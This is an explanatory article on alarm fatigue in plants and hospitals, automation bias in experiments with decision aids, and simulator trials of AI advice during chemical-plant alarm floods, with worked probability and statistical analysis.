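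The nurses on duty had less evidence than the researchers because the bedside screen displayed only two of the seven electrical traces. Sometimes the only trace that showed a normal heartbeat was one of the other five. In one case, six traces resembled a lethal rhythm, probably because the patient was doing something like brushing their teeth, while the seventh was normal.

A true alarm may still need no action. The researchers counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device was already correcting it. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

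Nobody should apply the 88.8% to a refinery, where the sensors and the causes of error are different. But false alarms can predominate anywhere if the fault is rare. Suppose a system checks a pump for a fault that is present at one check in 10,000. It detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm at 1% of checks on a healthy pump. A million checks will include 100 faults, which produce 99 true alarms, and 999,900 healthy readings, which produce about 9,999 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is

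$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.01$$

Here $s$ is the share of faults that the system detects, $p$ is the share of checks at which the fault is present, and $f$ is the share of fault-free checks that set off an alarm. About 99% of this system's alarms would be false, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. If each alarm took 49 seconds, an operator would spend about 83 minutes on alarms for every real fault.

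Making the system more sensitive would add at most one true alarm. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the alarm sounds only when a second, equally good sensor agrees, a million checks give about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about half of the alarms are true. This works only if the sensors fail independently, which they would not if a lightning strike or a blocked pipe affected both.

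Operators would have good reason to respond less often to alarms that are usually false, and there are signs that people do. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false, and links this to nurses ignoring alarms or turning them off. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020) also mentions slower reactions. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 death at an American hospital, where several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's cardiac arrest and no one working on the unit remembered hearing them.

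It is harder to say how steeply responses fall as false alarms increase. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023), staff acted on 5% of 600,452 monitor alarms in a month. If the other 95% needed no action, the staff responded correctly. A useful measure would be the share of true, important alarms that people answered at different levels of false alarms, but none of these hospital figures provides it.

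### Reducing alarms without AI

For each alarm, a rationalisation team asks what the operator should do, how long that takes and what happens if nobody responds. Strobhar estimates that 40% to 50% of alarms at a plant that has never rationalised its alarms either need no action or duplicate another alarm.

The consequence of not responding to an alarm determines its priority, and Strobhar finds that teams tend to exaggerate that consequence. In one example, a high level in a vessel lets liquid through to a compressor, which then shuts itself down. The shutdown is disruptive, but a team that imagines a fire and deaths instead will give the alarm top priority. If teams do this often enough, most of a plant's alarms end up high priority, as they were at Milford Haven.

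Reising and Montgomery give before-and-after figures, which they call anecdotal, from several sites. At one site, rationalisation cut the average alarm rate by about a third, even though the team increased the number of configured alarms by nearly 20%. Monthly work on the most frequent alarms then brought the rate down to about 6% of its original level over the next few years. Another site had been rationalising for ten years and still had high alarm rates. Its average rate fell by about 75% in six months once it began routinely tracking and fixing its most frequent alarms.

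Much of the work of reducing alarms is ordinary maintenance. Lloyd's Register found that fixing the ten most frequent alarms could cut a ship's alarm load by nearly 40%. In a six-month pilot on a cruise ship, engineers cut alarms by almost half by replacing faulty sensors, correcting valve installations and tuning existing systems. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that another cruise ship could cut its alarms by 32% in the first seven days.

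Floods are harder to reduce than average alarm rates. Reising and Montgomery compared older units with newer, fully rationalised ones of the same type. The older units had up to seven times the average alarm rate, but only two to three times as many floods. The site that cut its average alarm rate by 75% also kept having floods after major upsets. A flood can consist entirely of alarms that are individually sensible, so a team that reviews them one at a time may keep them all.

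Suppression by plant state deals with this more directly. The control system changes or hides alarms according to what the plant is doing. If operators have stopped a pump on purpose, for example, low flow downstream is expected and needs no alarm. Grouping combines alarms that share a cause. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites a study in which researchers cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80% using fault trees, which map how component failures lead to larger ones.

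Plants often introduce several remedies together, so it is hard to tell which one worked. At Romania's largest refinery, staff reviewed alarm limits, priorities and suppression. According to Emerson, which supplied the software, alarms fell from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000. The new rate is about 3.5 alarms per operator every ten minutes. If the number of operators stayed the same, the old rate was roughly 140. The new rate is still more than three times the EEMUA target and above the action limit in Emerson's own table, although Emerson describes it as within recommended limits.

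All these methods can hide an alarm that matters. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) calculated that lowering the blood oxygen limit from 90% to 88% might remove 30% of low-oxygen alarms, and that adding a ten-second delay might raise this to 55%. These figures are maximums, because the data did not show which readings would have kept falling. Drew and colleagues had better data for one type of alarm, a change in the heart trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Only 9% of these alarms lasted more than a minute, the minimum for that diagnosis. A one-minute delay would have silenced the other 91%, but it would also have delayed every important warning by a minute.

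Removing an apparently redundant alarm can also take away a cue. The Energy Institute warns that experienced operators may have learned that a certain alarm comes early in a particular failure, and may use it as a prompt to look for other symptoms. Such an alarm looks useless in the log because operators take no recorded action in response. Strobhar is less worried, having never examined an alarm-related event caused by a missing alarm. This is some reassurance, but plants with too many alarms provide little evidence about the effects of having too few. Strobhar also reports an operator who saw no use for an alarm but said "I feel better having it". An engineer with only the log cannot tell whether an alarm is a useful cue or merely reassures the operator.

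### What a log leaves out

An alarm count can fall without the plant becoming safer. The IChemE Safety Centre lists several ways to stop an active alarm from reaching the operator, including shelving, which hides it temporarily, and taking it out of service. Havtil asked about hidden alarms in all 42 drilling cabins and received no data. Lloyd's Register found that some ships' crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed alarm circuits. A bypass may reduce the number of alarms in the log, depending on where the crew makes it.

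An acknowledgement is also weak evidence that an operator has understood an alarm. An operator who only wants the noise to stop presses the same button, and in a flood may press it equally fast. Bransby and Jenkinson, quoted by Atkinson, wrote that an alarm system is there to make things happen "inside the operator's head". Yet according to *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages*, most standards measure how many alarms operators receive, and only a few cover what operators then do.

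An alternative is to ask operators how useful each alarm was, and EEMUA 191 recommends a questionnaire for this. Atkinson tested it on qualified operators from one British plant, who rated identical alarms during two simulator training exercises. In one exercise, 13 operators rated 28 alarms. They all agreed that one alarm required action. For another alarm, two said it required action, five said it called for a check, four said they merely noted it, one said it was of little use and one said it was a nuisance. Agreement in the two exercises was 0.175 and 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

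The questionnaire may explain part of the disagreement, since "check" and "noted" are easy to confuse. But if trained colleagues really disagree this much about which alarms need action, a rationalisation team's verdict will depend on who is on the team. It would also be hard to define a correct ranking for a decision aid that ranks alarms.

More detailed records might narrow the gap. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) looks for behaviour that could predict whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm. Earlier studies of workload used records of the screens operators opened, the objects they selected and the values they entered, along with features of their speech. But when researchers tried to analyse such data from a gas company, they found it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour because of how the company had recorded it.

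## Experiments on automation bias

In a laboratory, researchers can observe much of what plant logs leave out. They can make a decision aid give a wrong diagnosis at a chosen moment, record which readings a person opens before accepting the diagnosis, and give the same fault to people who have no aid. Most of the experiments used students and simplified simulations, so their error rates do not carry over to a refinery or a cockpit. The experiments are better evidence about what leads people to catch or miss a wrong answer.

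### Simulated flights

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes probably the best-known early experiment, a 1999 study by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge entered a red zone. Half also had a decision aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always correct.

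Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions, or 65%, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. With the aid, there were about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. So if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid did more harm than good. That could easily be true in a plant, where the faults an aid handles badly may be the rare and dangerous ones.

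Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 96 of whom worked in pairs. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, although the second student also had to solve multiplication problems and so could not monitor full-time. Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction nor telling students that they must verify had a significant effect. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong directions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they made just as many omission errors.

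Professional pilots followed wrong advice too. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with glass cockpits, which have computer displays in place of most dials. In one event, the automation falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had a reminder of five other indications of fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a message but would reduce it to idle.

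Even if losing a healthy engine is usually less dangerous than leaving a burning one running, the pilots could have idled the engine instead of shutting it down. Idling it would have reduced the danger and left time to look for the other signs, as the pilots seem to have recognised when nobody was hurrying them. Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

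### A simulated control room

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin extended this research from the cockpit to process control. Its AutoCAMS program simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically regulates variables such as oxygen, pressure and temperature until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. A decision aid then raises an alarm and names the fault. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flows and graphs, but each reading appears only after a mouse click and disappears after ten seconds, so the log of clicks shows what they looked at. They also have two small side tasks, one of which is to record the carbon dioxide level once a minute.

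Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation to test whether people check more after seeing an aid fail. Some participants saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report that the participants who had seen the failures later checked diagnoses more thoroughly. But while the aid was silent, they looked at the plant no more than the others did.

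Bahner and colleagues then tested how 23 engineering students responded when the aid failed to report a fault. About half had experienced two such failures in training, while the rest had only heard a warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the first group missed it too, against 80% of the second. At the next missed fault the difference had almost vanished, presumably because everyone had by then seen the aid fail. But experience of missed faults did not protect students against wrong diagnoses, and about three-quarters of each group followed one.

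A simulator course needs examples of both faults that an aid misses and faults that it misdiagnoses, because an operator who has learned to look for missed faults may not have learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of a fault-diagnosis aid with no aid at all, with 14 students in each group. The simplest version only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried them out once the student agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. It misled 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%), even though the experimenters had explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

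Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation just after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the five who had opened them all, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain the decision to follow it.

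Half of the 88 students had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of these 44 (5%) followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). Trust among those who saw the early failure recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything as it recovered.

Across the Berlin experiments, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 5% to 74%. The groups were small, and the faults and training differed, so none of these figures is a general rate of automation bias. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable, especially those by Manzey and colleagues, who randomly assigned students to groups.

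### Why people follow wrong advice

People may follow an aid to save effort, since accepting a diagnosis is easier than working one out. The Berlin students' behaviour partly fits this explanation. In the 2012 experiment with three versions of the aid, they opened about 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults. To confirm the hardest faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch the result, and they completed about 91% of the necessary steps. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip the adjustments. Over time, students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making their diagnoses worse.

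Operators may also check less because other tasks take their attention, which is the main explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. According to that review, experts become complacent as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome the problem. In Skitka's first experiment, the joystick task demanded constant attention, so students had a reason to leave the gauges to the aid. But even if students with the aid shifted attention from the gauges to the joystick task, they followed the moving target no better than students without the aid and found the work just as difficult.

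A third possibility is that people treat the aid as an expert, or as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. Students in Skitka's experiment made more errors of both kinds if they believed that the aid made them more accurate or relieved them of responsibility, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Handing over responsibility explains this better than deference to an expert does, because people can leave a job to a colleague they consider mediocre.

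None of these accounts quite fits the students who opened the right readings but failed to take them in. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking at. Such lapses also make checking hard to measure, because these students would look careful in a log of clicks or eye movements. An interface that forced operators to open every relevant reading might produce more clicks without helping them notice more.

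Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" obscures such differences. It implies that the person trusted the computer too much, so organisations favour training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. An operator who skips a check because it takes too long needs a quicker way to check. An operator who looks at a contradictory reading but does not take it in may need a display that makes the contradiction obvious. That operator could also fail to take in an explanation of the aid's reasoning.

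### When a check is worth the time

Skipping a check is not always a mistake. If an aid is nearly always right and its mistakes are cheap, an operator who checks everything wastes time. Let $r$ be the share of diagnoses that are right and $d$ the chance that a check exposes a wrong one. Let $t$ be the time a check takes, and $C$ the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis, expressed as an equivalent amount of the operator's time. Checking pays when

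$$(1-r)\,d\,C > t$$

Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time, a check takes 20 seconds and catches four out of five wrong diagnoses, and acting on a wrong diagnosis adds 20 minutes of work. A check then saves an average of $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}200 = 48$ seconds, more than twice the time it takes. If the aid is right 99% of the time, a check saves less than ten seconds on average and is not worth making. Checking breaks even when the aid is right about 97.9% of the time.

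Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error could do. If a wrong diagnosis could destroy equipment worth 100 hours of work, checking would be worthwhile unless the aid was wrong less than about once in 14,000 cases. Few operators could know that an aid was that reliable.

This calculation assumes that the operator has 20 seconds to spare, which may not be true in an alarm flood. Suppose it takes five seconds to read and accept a diagnosis, so that accepting it with a check takes 25. (In the 2012 experiment, students with an aid took an average of 21 to 28 seconds from the alarm to the repair order.) If the operator responds to every diagnosis and uses any remaining time for checks, ten minutes with an aid that is right 95% of the time would look like this:

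| Diagnoses in ten minutes | Diagnoses the operator can check | Wrong diagnoses accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 80 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 0 | 6.0 |

When the number of diagnoses rises twelvefold, the operator accepts 60 times as many wrong ones, although the aid is no less accurate and the operator no less skilled. Above 120 diagnoses, the operator cannot even accept them all, and checking one means leaving four others unanswered. A check is then worthwhile only if acting on that diagnosis when it is wrong would do more than 100 times as much harm as leaving an average one unanswered.

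An overloaded operator should therefore check the few diagnoses that would do the most damage if wrong. But the operator can't use alarm priorities to identify them if most alarms have high priority, as at Milford Haven.

By the same arithmetic, some of what experimenters count as automation bias may be sensible. After a wrong repair order in AutoCAMS, the student lost a minute to the repair and had to do some extra manual control before trying again. The aid was wrong in one test case out of 19. Even if a wrong order wasted two minutes, a check that exposed four errors out of five would have saved only about five seconds on average, probably less than the check took. The students had little else at stake, since they received €70 for completing the study. Judging them only on the one case where the aid failed will make almost any policy of trusting it look foolish.

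This objection accounts for skipped checks but not for the 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the aid. They had already spent time checking and gained nothing from it. The objection is also weaker for Skitka's first experiment, where the aid failed on 12% of events and a glance at the gauge or map would have exposed the error. In a real plant, much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on other people, so a check that isn't worth the time to an operator may be well worth it to people who live nearby.

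Relying on an aid when it gives no alert can also be rational. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for clinicians' tendency to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe, whatever the system's miss rate. They imagine an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. If 2% of patients have a nodule and the AI correctly clears 90% of those who do not, a clear result reduces the chance of a nodule from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 900, so a radiologist has good reason to feel reassured. It would be a mistake to feel equally reassured about a type of nodule that the AI usually misses.

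Karraz and Shahin have not tested their hypothesis, but it points to a gap in the usual remedies. Cognitive forcing cannot help when the system gives no alert, and neither can an explanation that appears only with an alert.

### Workload, expertise and newer AI

If lack of time makes checking less worthwhile, a heavier workload should make people rely more on an aid. Karraz and Shahin cite research by Jacobs and colleagues in which machine-learning recommendations influenced clinicians' treatment decisions even when the recommendations were poor, and had more influence when the clinicians were under greater mental load.

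A single task can also overload a person. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review of the experiments, found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnoses that took a lot of work to verify, and questioned the common view that it occurs only when people are multitasking. Similarly, the Berlin students checked complicated faults less completely. An operator with one alarm and a dozen readings to compare may be as tempted to accept a diagnosis as an operator with a dozen simple alarms.

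Expertise does not prevent automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it.

People sometimes rely less on a flawed AI without being able to say what is wrong with it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) asked 260 people online to select job applicants with the help of a simulated algorithm. For some participants, the algorithm's scores contained an ethnic bias. When asked directly, about 60% of these participants had not noticed it. Yet the group as a whole changed more of the scores than participants with an unbiased algorithm.

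Hiring allows more time than an alarm flood, and these participants could compare the applicants' qualifications directly. Their vague suspicion might also be of limited use to an operator, who has to know which diagnosis to reject. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the group concerned were less likely to notice the bias. Similarly, an operator might miss the aid's error if it reports a fault the operator already expects, because the operator then has less reason to look for contrary evidence.

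### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automating less might prevent such errors by keeping people involved. This idea is based on the lumberjack model, named for the saying "The higher the tree, the harder it falls", which is the subtitle of *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021). The model predicts that the more work automation takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the worse people perform when it fails. In support of this, a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance and, to a lesser extent, lower workload, but also with worse situation awareness and worse performance after a failure.

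In a 2001 flight simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to respond to ice on either the wings or the tail, which require different actions. One aid only identified where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid also recommended an action.

Only some of the AutoCAMS results fitted the model. Students who worked with the most automated aid did not improve at controlling the system by hand, while users of the other two did. But the wrong diagnosis misled six of the 14 students with the simplest aid, seven of 14 with the middle one and five of 14 with the most automated. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the results give no sign that a less automated aid protects people from commission errors.

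In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the working of a whole plant. They did not find the predicted trade-offs. Their talk slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, explain how four nuclear simulator studies led them to doubt the model.

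Two of the studies, both from 2002, varied how much of a written operating procedure the computer carried out. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on how participants handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. In the other, which used licensed operators, more automation had no detectable effect on task performance or workload.

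In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Plant experts identified 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the process. After examining these more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning used simulator records to try to reproduce specialists' classification of six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. They counted the active controllers, protection systems and automatic programs, and measured how long each one ran and how much the operators did by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Designers cannot use the model to choose between two real situations if nobody can say which is more automated, even if the model is true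 of simple laboratory tasks.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that Jamieson and Skraaning's 2020 study was not a fair test of the lumberjack model. They argued that it used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness poorly and may have had too few participants. They also thought the operators' own ratings supported the model. They concluded that Jamieson and Skraaning had claimed too much, and called for more research in complex settings.

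The worry about small samples is justified for the 2002 experiment that found more efficient routine work. Its published statistics imply that only six people took part, if each worked at all three levels of automation. With so few people, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The slides also describe most of the participants as engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts.

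Jamieson and Skraaning have a better defence of the experiment that used licensed operators. Its methods were much like those of other experiments in the same laboratory that had detected the expected effects, and its measure of situation awareness was sensitive to differences between scenarios. In a response to another critic, they also defend the general approach of learning from prototypes and realistic simulators rather than from "models of questionable predictive value".

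The two sides disagree about whether failures get worse as automation does more, not about whether people sometimes follow a wrong diagnosis, which happened at every level of automation in Berlin. Licensed operators have colleagues, written procedures and years of experience with their plant, any of which might help them catch such an error. The nuclear studies mainly varied how much work the automation did, so they cannot show how much those advantages help against a plausible but wrong diagnosis during an alarm flood.

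## Simulator trials of AI advice during plant upsets

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant, including during an alarm flood. With the advice, people reacted much faster to faults that set off few alarms. The advice brought no clear improvement during the flood, but colouring the alarms by priority, a much simpler change, seems to have prevented some failures. The team described the experiment in several articles, but these cover largely the same participants, so they do not independently confirm the results.

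### Four groups and three faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator trial with 92 volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. After a five-minute video and 30 to 45 minutes of training, each worked with three screens showing an overview of the plant, detailed diagrams of its sections, and an alarm list with other support. The simulated plant had 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant.

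The researchers formed four groups of 23 and gave each group one more kind of support than the last. The baseline group saw every alarm in white and looked up procedures in a paper booklet. The priority group had the same booklet, but its alarms were coloured red, orange or yellow by importance. The screen group had coloured alarms and could open the procedures on a display. The AI group had everything the screen group had, plus a box with advice. The researchers call the colouring alarm rationalisation, but it was a much lighter change than the reviews at working plants because it did not remove or merge any alarms.

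Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order. In the controller fault, the automatic control of nitrogen into the methanol tank failed. The pressure fell as the pump kept drawing methanol out. Unless the operator set the nitrogen flow by hand, air could enter and form a flammable mixture. In the supply fault, the main source of nitrogen failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the cooling fault, a temperature control in the heat-recovery section failed, and adjusting it by hand did not help. The operator had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to repair it, and had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18-minute test ended. Only the cooling fault caused an alarm flood.

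### How the aid chooses its advice

The decision aid uses a dynamic influence diagram, a probability model of the plant that also includes the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome, repeated over a series of time steps. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built much of it from physical equations. For the pressure in the methanol tank they used the gas law:

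$$P = \frac{m_g \times 8{,}314 \times 298}{28\,V_g}$$

Here $P$ is the pressure in pascals, $m_g$ the mass of nitrogen in kilograms, $V_g$ the volume of gas in cubic metres, 298 the temperature in kelvin and 28 the molar mass of nitrogen. If the pump removes enough methanol to enlarge the gas space by 1% and no nitrogen replaces it, the pressure falls by about 1%, for example from 101,900 to 100,900 pascals. This is below the model's safe range of 101,200 to 102,600 pascals.

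To detect a fault, the aid looks for readings that do not belong together. It calculates a measure of conflict:

$$\text{conf}(e_1,\dots,e_n) = \log\frac{P(e_1)\times\dots\times P(e_n)}{P(e_1,\dots,e_n)}$$

The top of the fraction is how often the readings $e_1$ to $e_n$ would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they coincide according to the model. A positive logarithm means the readings clash. Suppose the nitrogen controller is on automatic 95% of the time and the flow is low 3.5% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time. The fraction is 0.95 × 0.035 / 0.01, or about 3.3, so its logarithm is positive. The aid then tests whether a fault would explain the clash. If the controller is faulty 1% of the time, and all three conditions hold 0.9% of the time, the fraction becomes 0.95 × 0.035 × 0.01 / 0.009, or about 0.04. Its logarithm is now negative, so the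 aid reports a controller fault.

This method depends on accurate instruments. A flow meter that wrongly read low would produce the same clash, and the worked examples do not include a failed flow meter. With instruments like those at Milford Haven, such an aid could identify the wrong equipment as faulty.

Once it has a fault, the aid ranks the possible actions by their expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_j U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j \mid e)$$

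For each action $a$, the aid multiplies the value $U$ of each possible outcome $h_j$ by its probability given the readings $e$, and adds up the results. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If leaving the controller on automatic carried a 10% chance of such a loss and manual control a 1% chance, the expected costs would be $100,000 and $10,000, so the aid would recommend manual control. It predicts ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps, so it can advise against an action that helps now but causes trouble later.

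The diagram recommends ranges instead of exact values, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour for the controller fault. A second program then suggests an exact value, in this case 5.6. It learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the plant moved further from its target. If its value lies outside the diagram's range, the operator sees only the range. This check protects against the second program's mistakes but not against a wrong diagnosis, because the range itself would then be wrong.

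The operator sees the name of the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps, then must acknowledge the advice and carry out the steps by hand. The fault name and consequences partly explain the advice, but no group received the same steps without this explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

### Faster reactions, but not in the flood

The researchers analysed results from 87 people, with 21 to 23 in each group. Mietkiewicz and colleagues give average times for 21 people in the screen group and 21 in the AI group. Reaction time is how long people took to switch the relevant controller to manual. Response time ends when the operator sets the nitrogen valve correctly in the controller fault, or switches to the backup in the supply fault.

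| Fault | Measure | Screen group | AI group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | Under 0.01 |
| Controller | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | Under 0.01 |
| Supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | Under 0.01 |
| Cooling, with flood | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Cooling, with flood | Response time | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

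(The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect.)

According to *Managing the unexpected*, the AI group also brought the tank pressure back to normal sooner in both nitrogen faults and had fewer alarms. The aid could name a fault before the first alarm, so some people fixed it before any alarm occurred. Part of the gain may therefore come from the early warning rather than the advice, but no group received only the early warning to test this.

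Faster reactions did not measurably reduce failures. Almost everyone coped with the controller fault, which left little room for improvement, and error rates in the supply fault did not differ significantly between the screen and AI groups. Reaction time was what the advice most clearly improved, but it did not help predict who would fail in either of the two models the researchers built from the simulator records. An earlier aid seems to have done better. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students software for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision times both fell by 25%.

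During the alarm flood, the only significant difference between the screen and AI groups was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). Whether this was good is unclear, because *Managing the unexpected* treats acknowledging many alarms both as a possible sign that someone has not recognised the critical one and as a sign of good alarm management. Participants were told to deal only with critical alarms, so the AI group may have been more distracted.

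Colouring the alarms was more useful. During the flood, the priority group let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm less often than the baseline group did (p = 0.034). Both groups had about the same number of alarms, so the colours probably worked by helping people choose which alarm to deal with. Baseline participants sometimes found the critical alarm only by trial and error, as Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Colours would help much less at a plant like Milford Haven, where most alarms would have been red.

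The AI group also had coloured alarms, so comparing it with the screen group tests whether AI advice adds anything when people already have coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The researchers did not directly compare the AI group with the priority group or the baseline group.

### How solid is the contrast?

*Managing the unexpected* reports p = 0.06 for response time in the flood but marks the difference as significant in its summary table, which also omits the result for acknowledged alarms. More importantly, "response time" in the flood is how long participants kept the temperature under control, up to a maximum of 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it the same way, the AI group lost control almost two minutes earlier on average than the screen group. That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the advice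 helped.

Another problem is that *Managing the unexpected* contains 96 significance tests, so about five would probably have come out below 0.05 even if none of the supports had any effect. A common correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0005. The AI group's faster reactions to the two nitrogen faults are significant even at this threshold, but neither of the main flood results is close to it. The AI group's extra acknowledgements were one significant result among ten flood comparisons with the screen group. If the comparisons were independent, ten would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time.

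The case for colours is somewhat stronger than the error rate alone suggests. Nine tests compared the priority and baseline groups in the alarm flood, so the corrected significance threshold is about 0.006. The difference in error rate does not meet this threshold, but the priority group also kept the temperature under control for significantly longer (p = 0.002). However, its settings were less accurate than the baseline group's.

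The experiment found no significant benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule one out. If about a third of participants overall succeeded in the alarm flood, the success rates of two groups of 21 would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to reach p = 0.05. An aid that helped three more people out of 21 succeed would be worth having in a refinery, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

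The researchers also estimated each group's chance of success in the flood with two statistical models, which rank the groups differently.

| Model | Baseline | Priority | Screen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The Bayesian network puts the priority group well ahead, and *Managing the unexpected* relies on it to suggest that coloured alarms with paper procedures work best in difficult conditions. The logistic regression puts the AI group first, but it has a single coefficient for "group", which implies that the researchers numbered the groups one to four and assumed that each step had the same effect on the odds of failure. If so, much of the steady rise from 31% to 45% comes from that assumption and from the easier faults, where AI did no harm. The Bayesian estimates are probably closer to what happened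 in the flood, though the gap between 22% and 52% is only about seven people.

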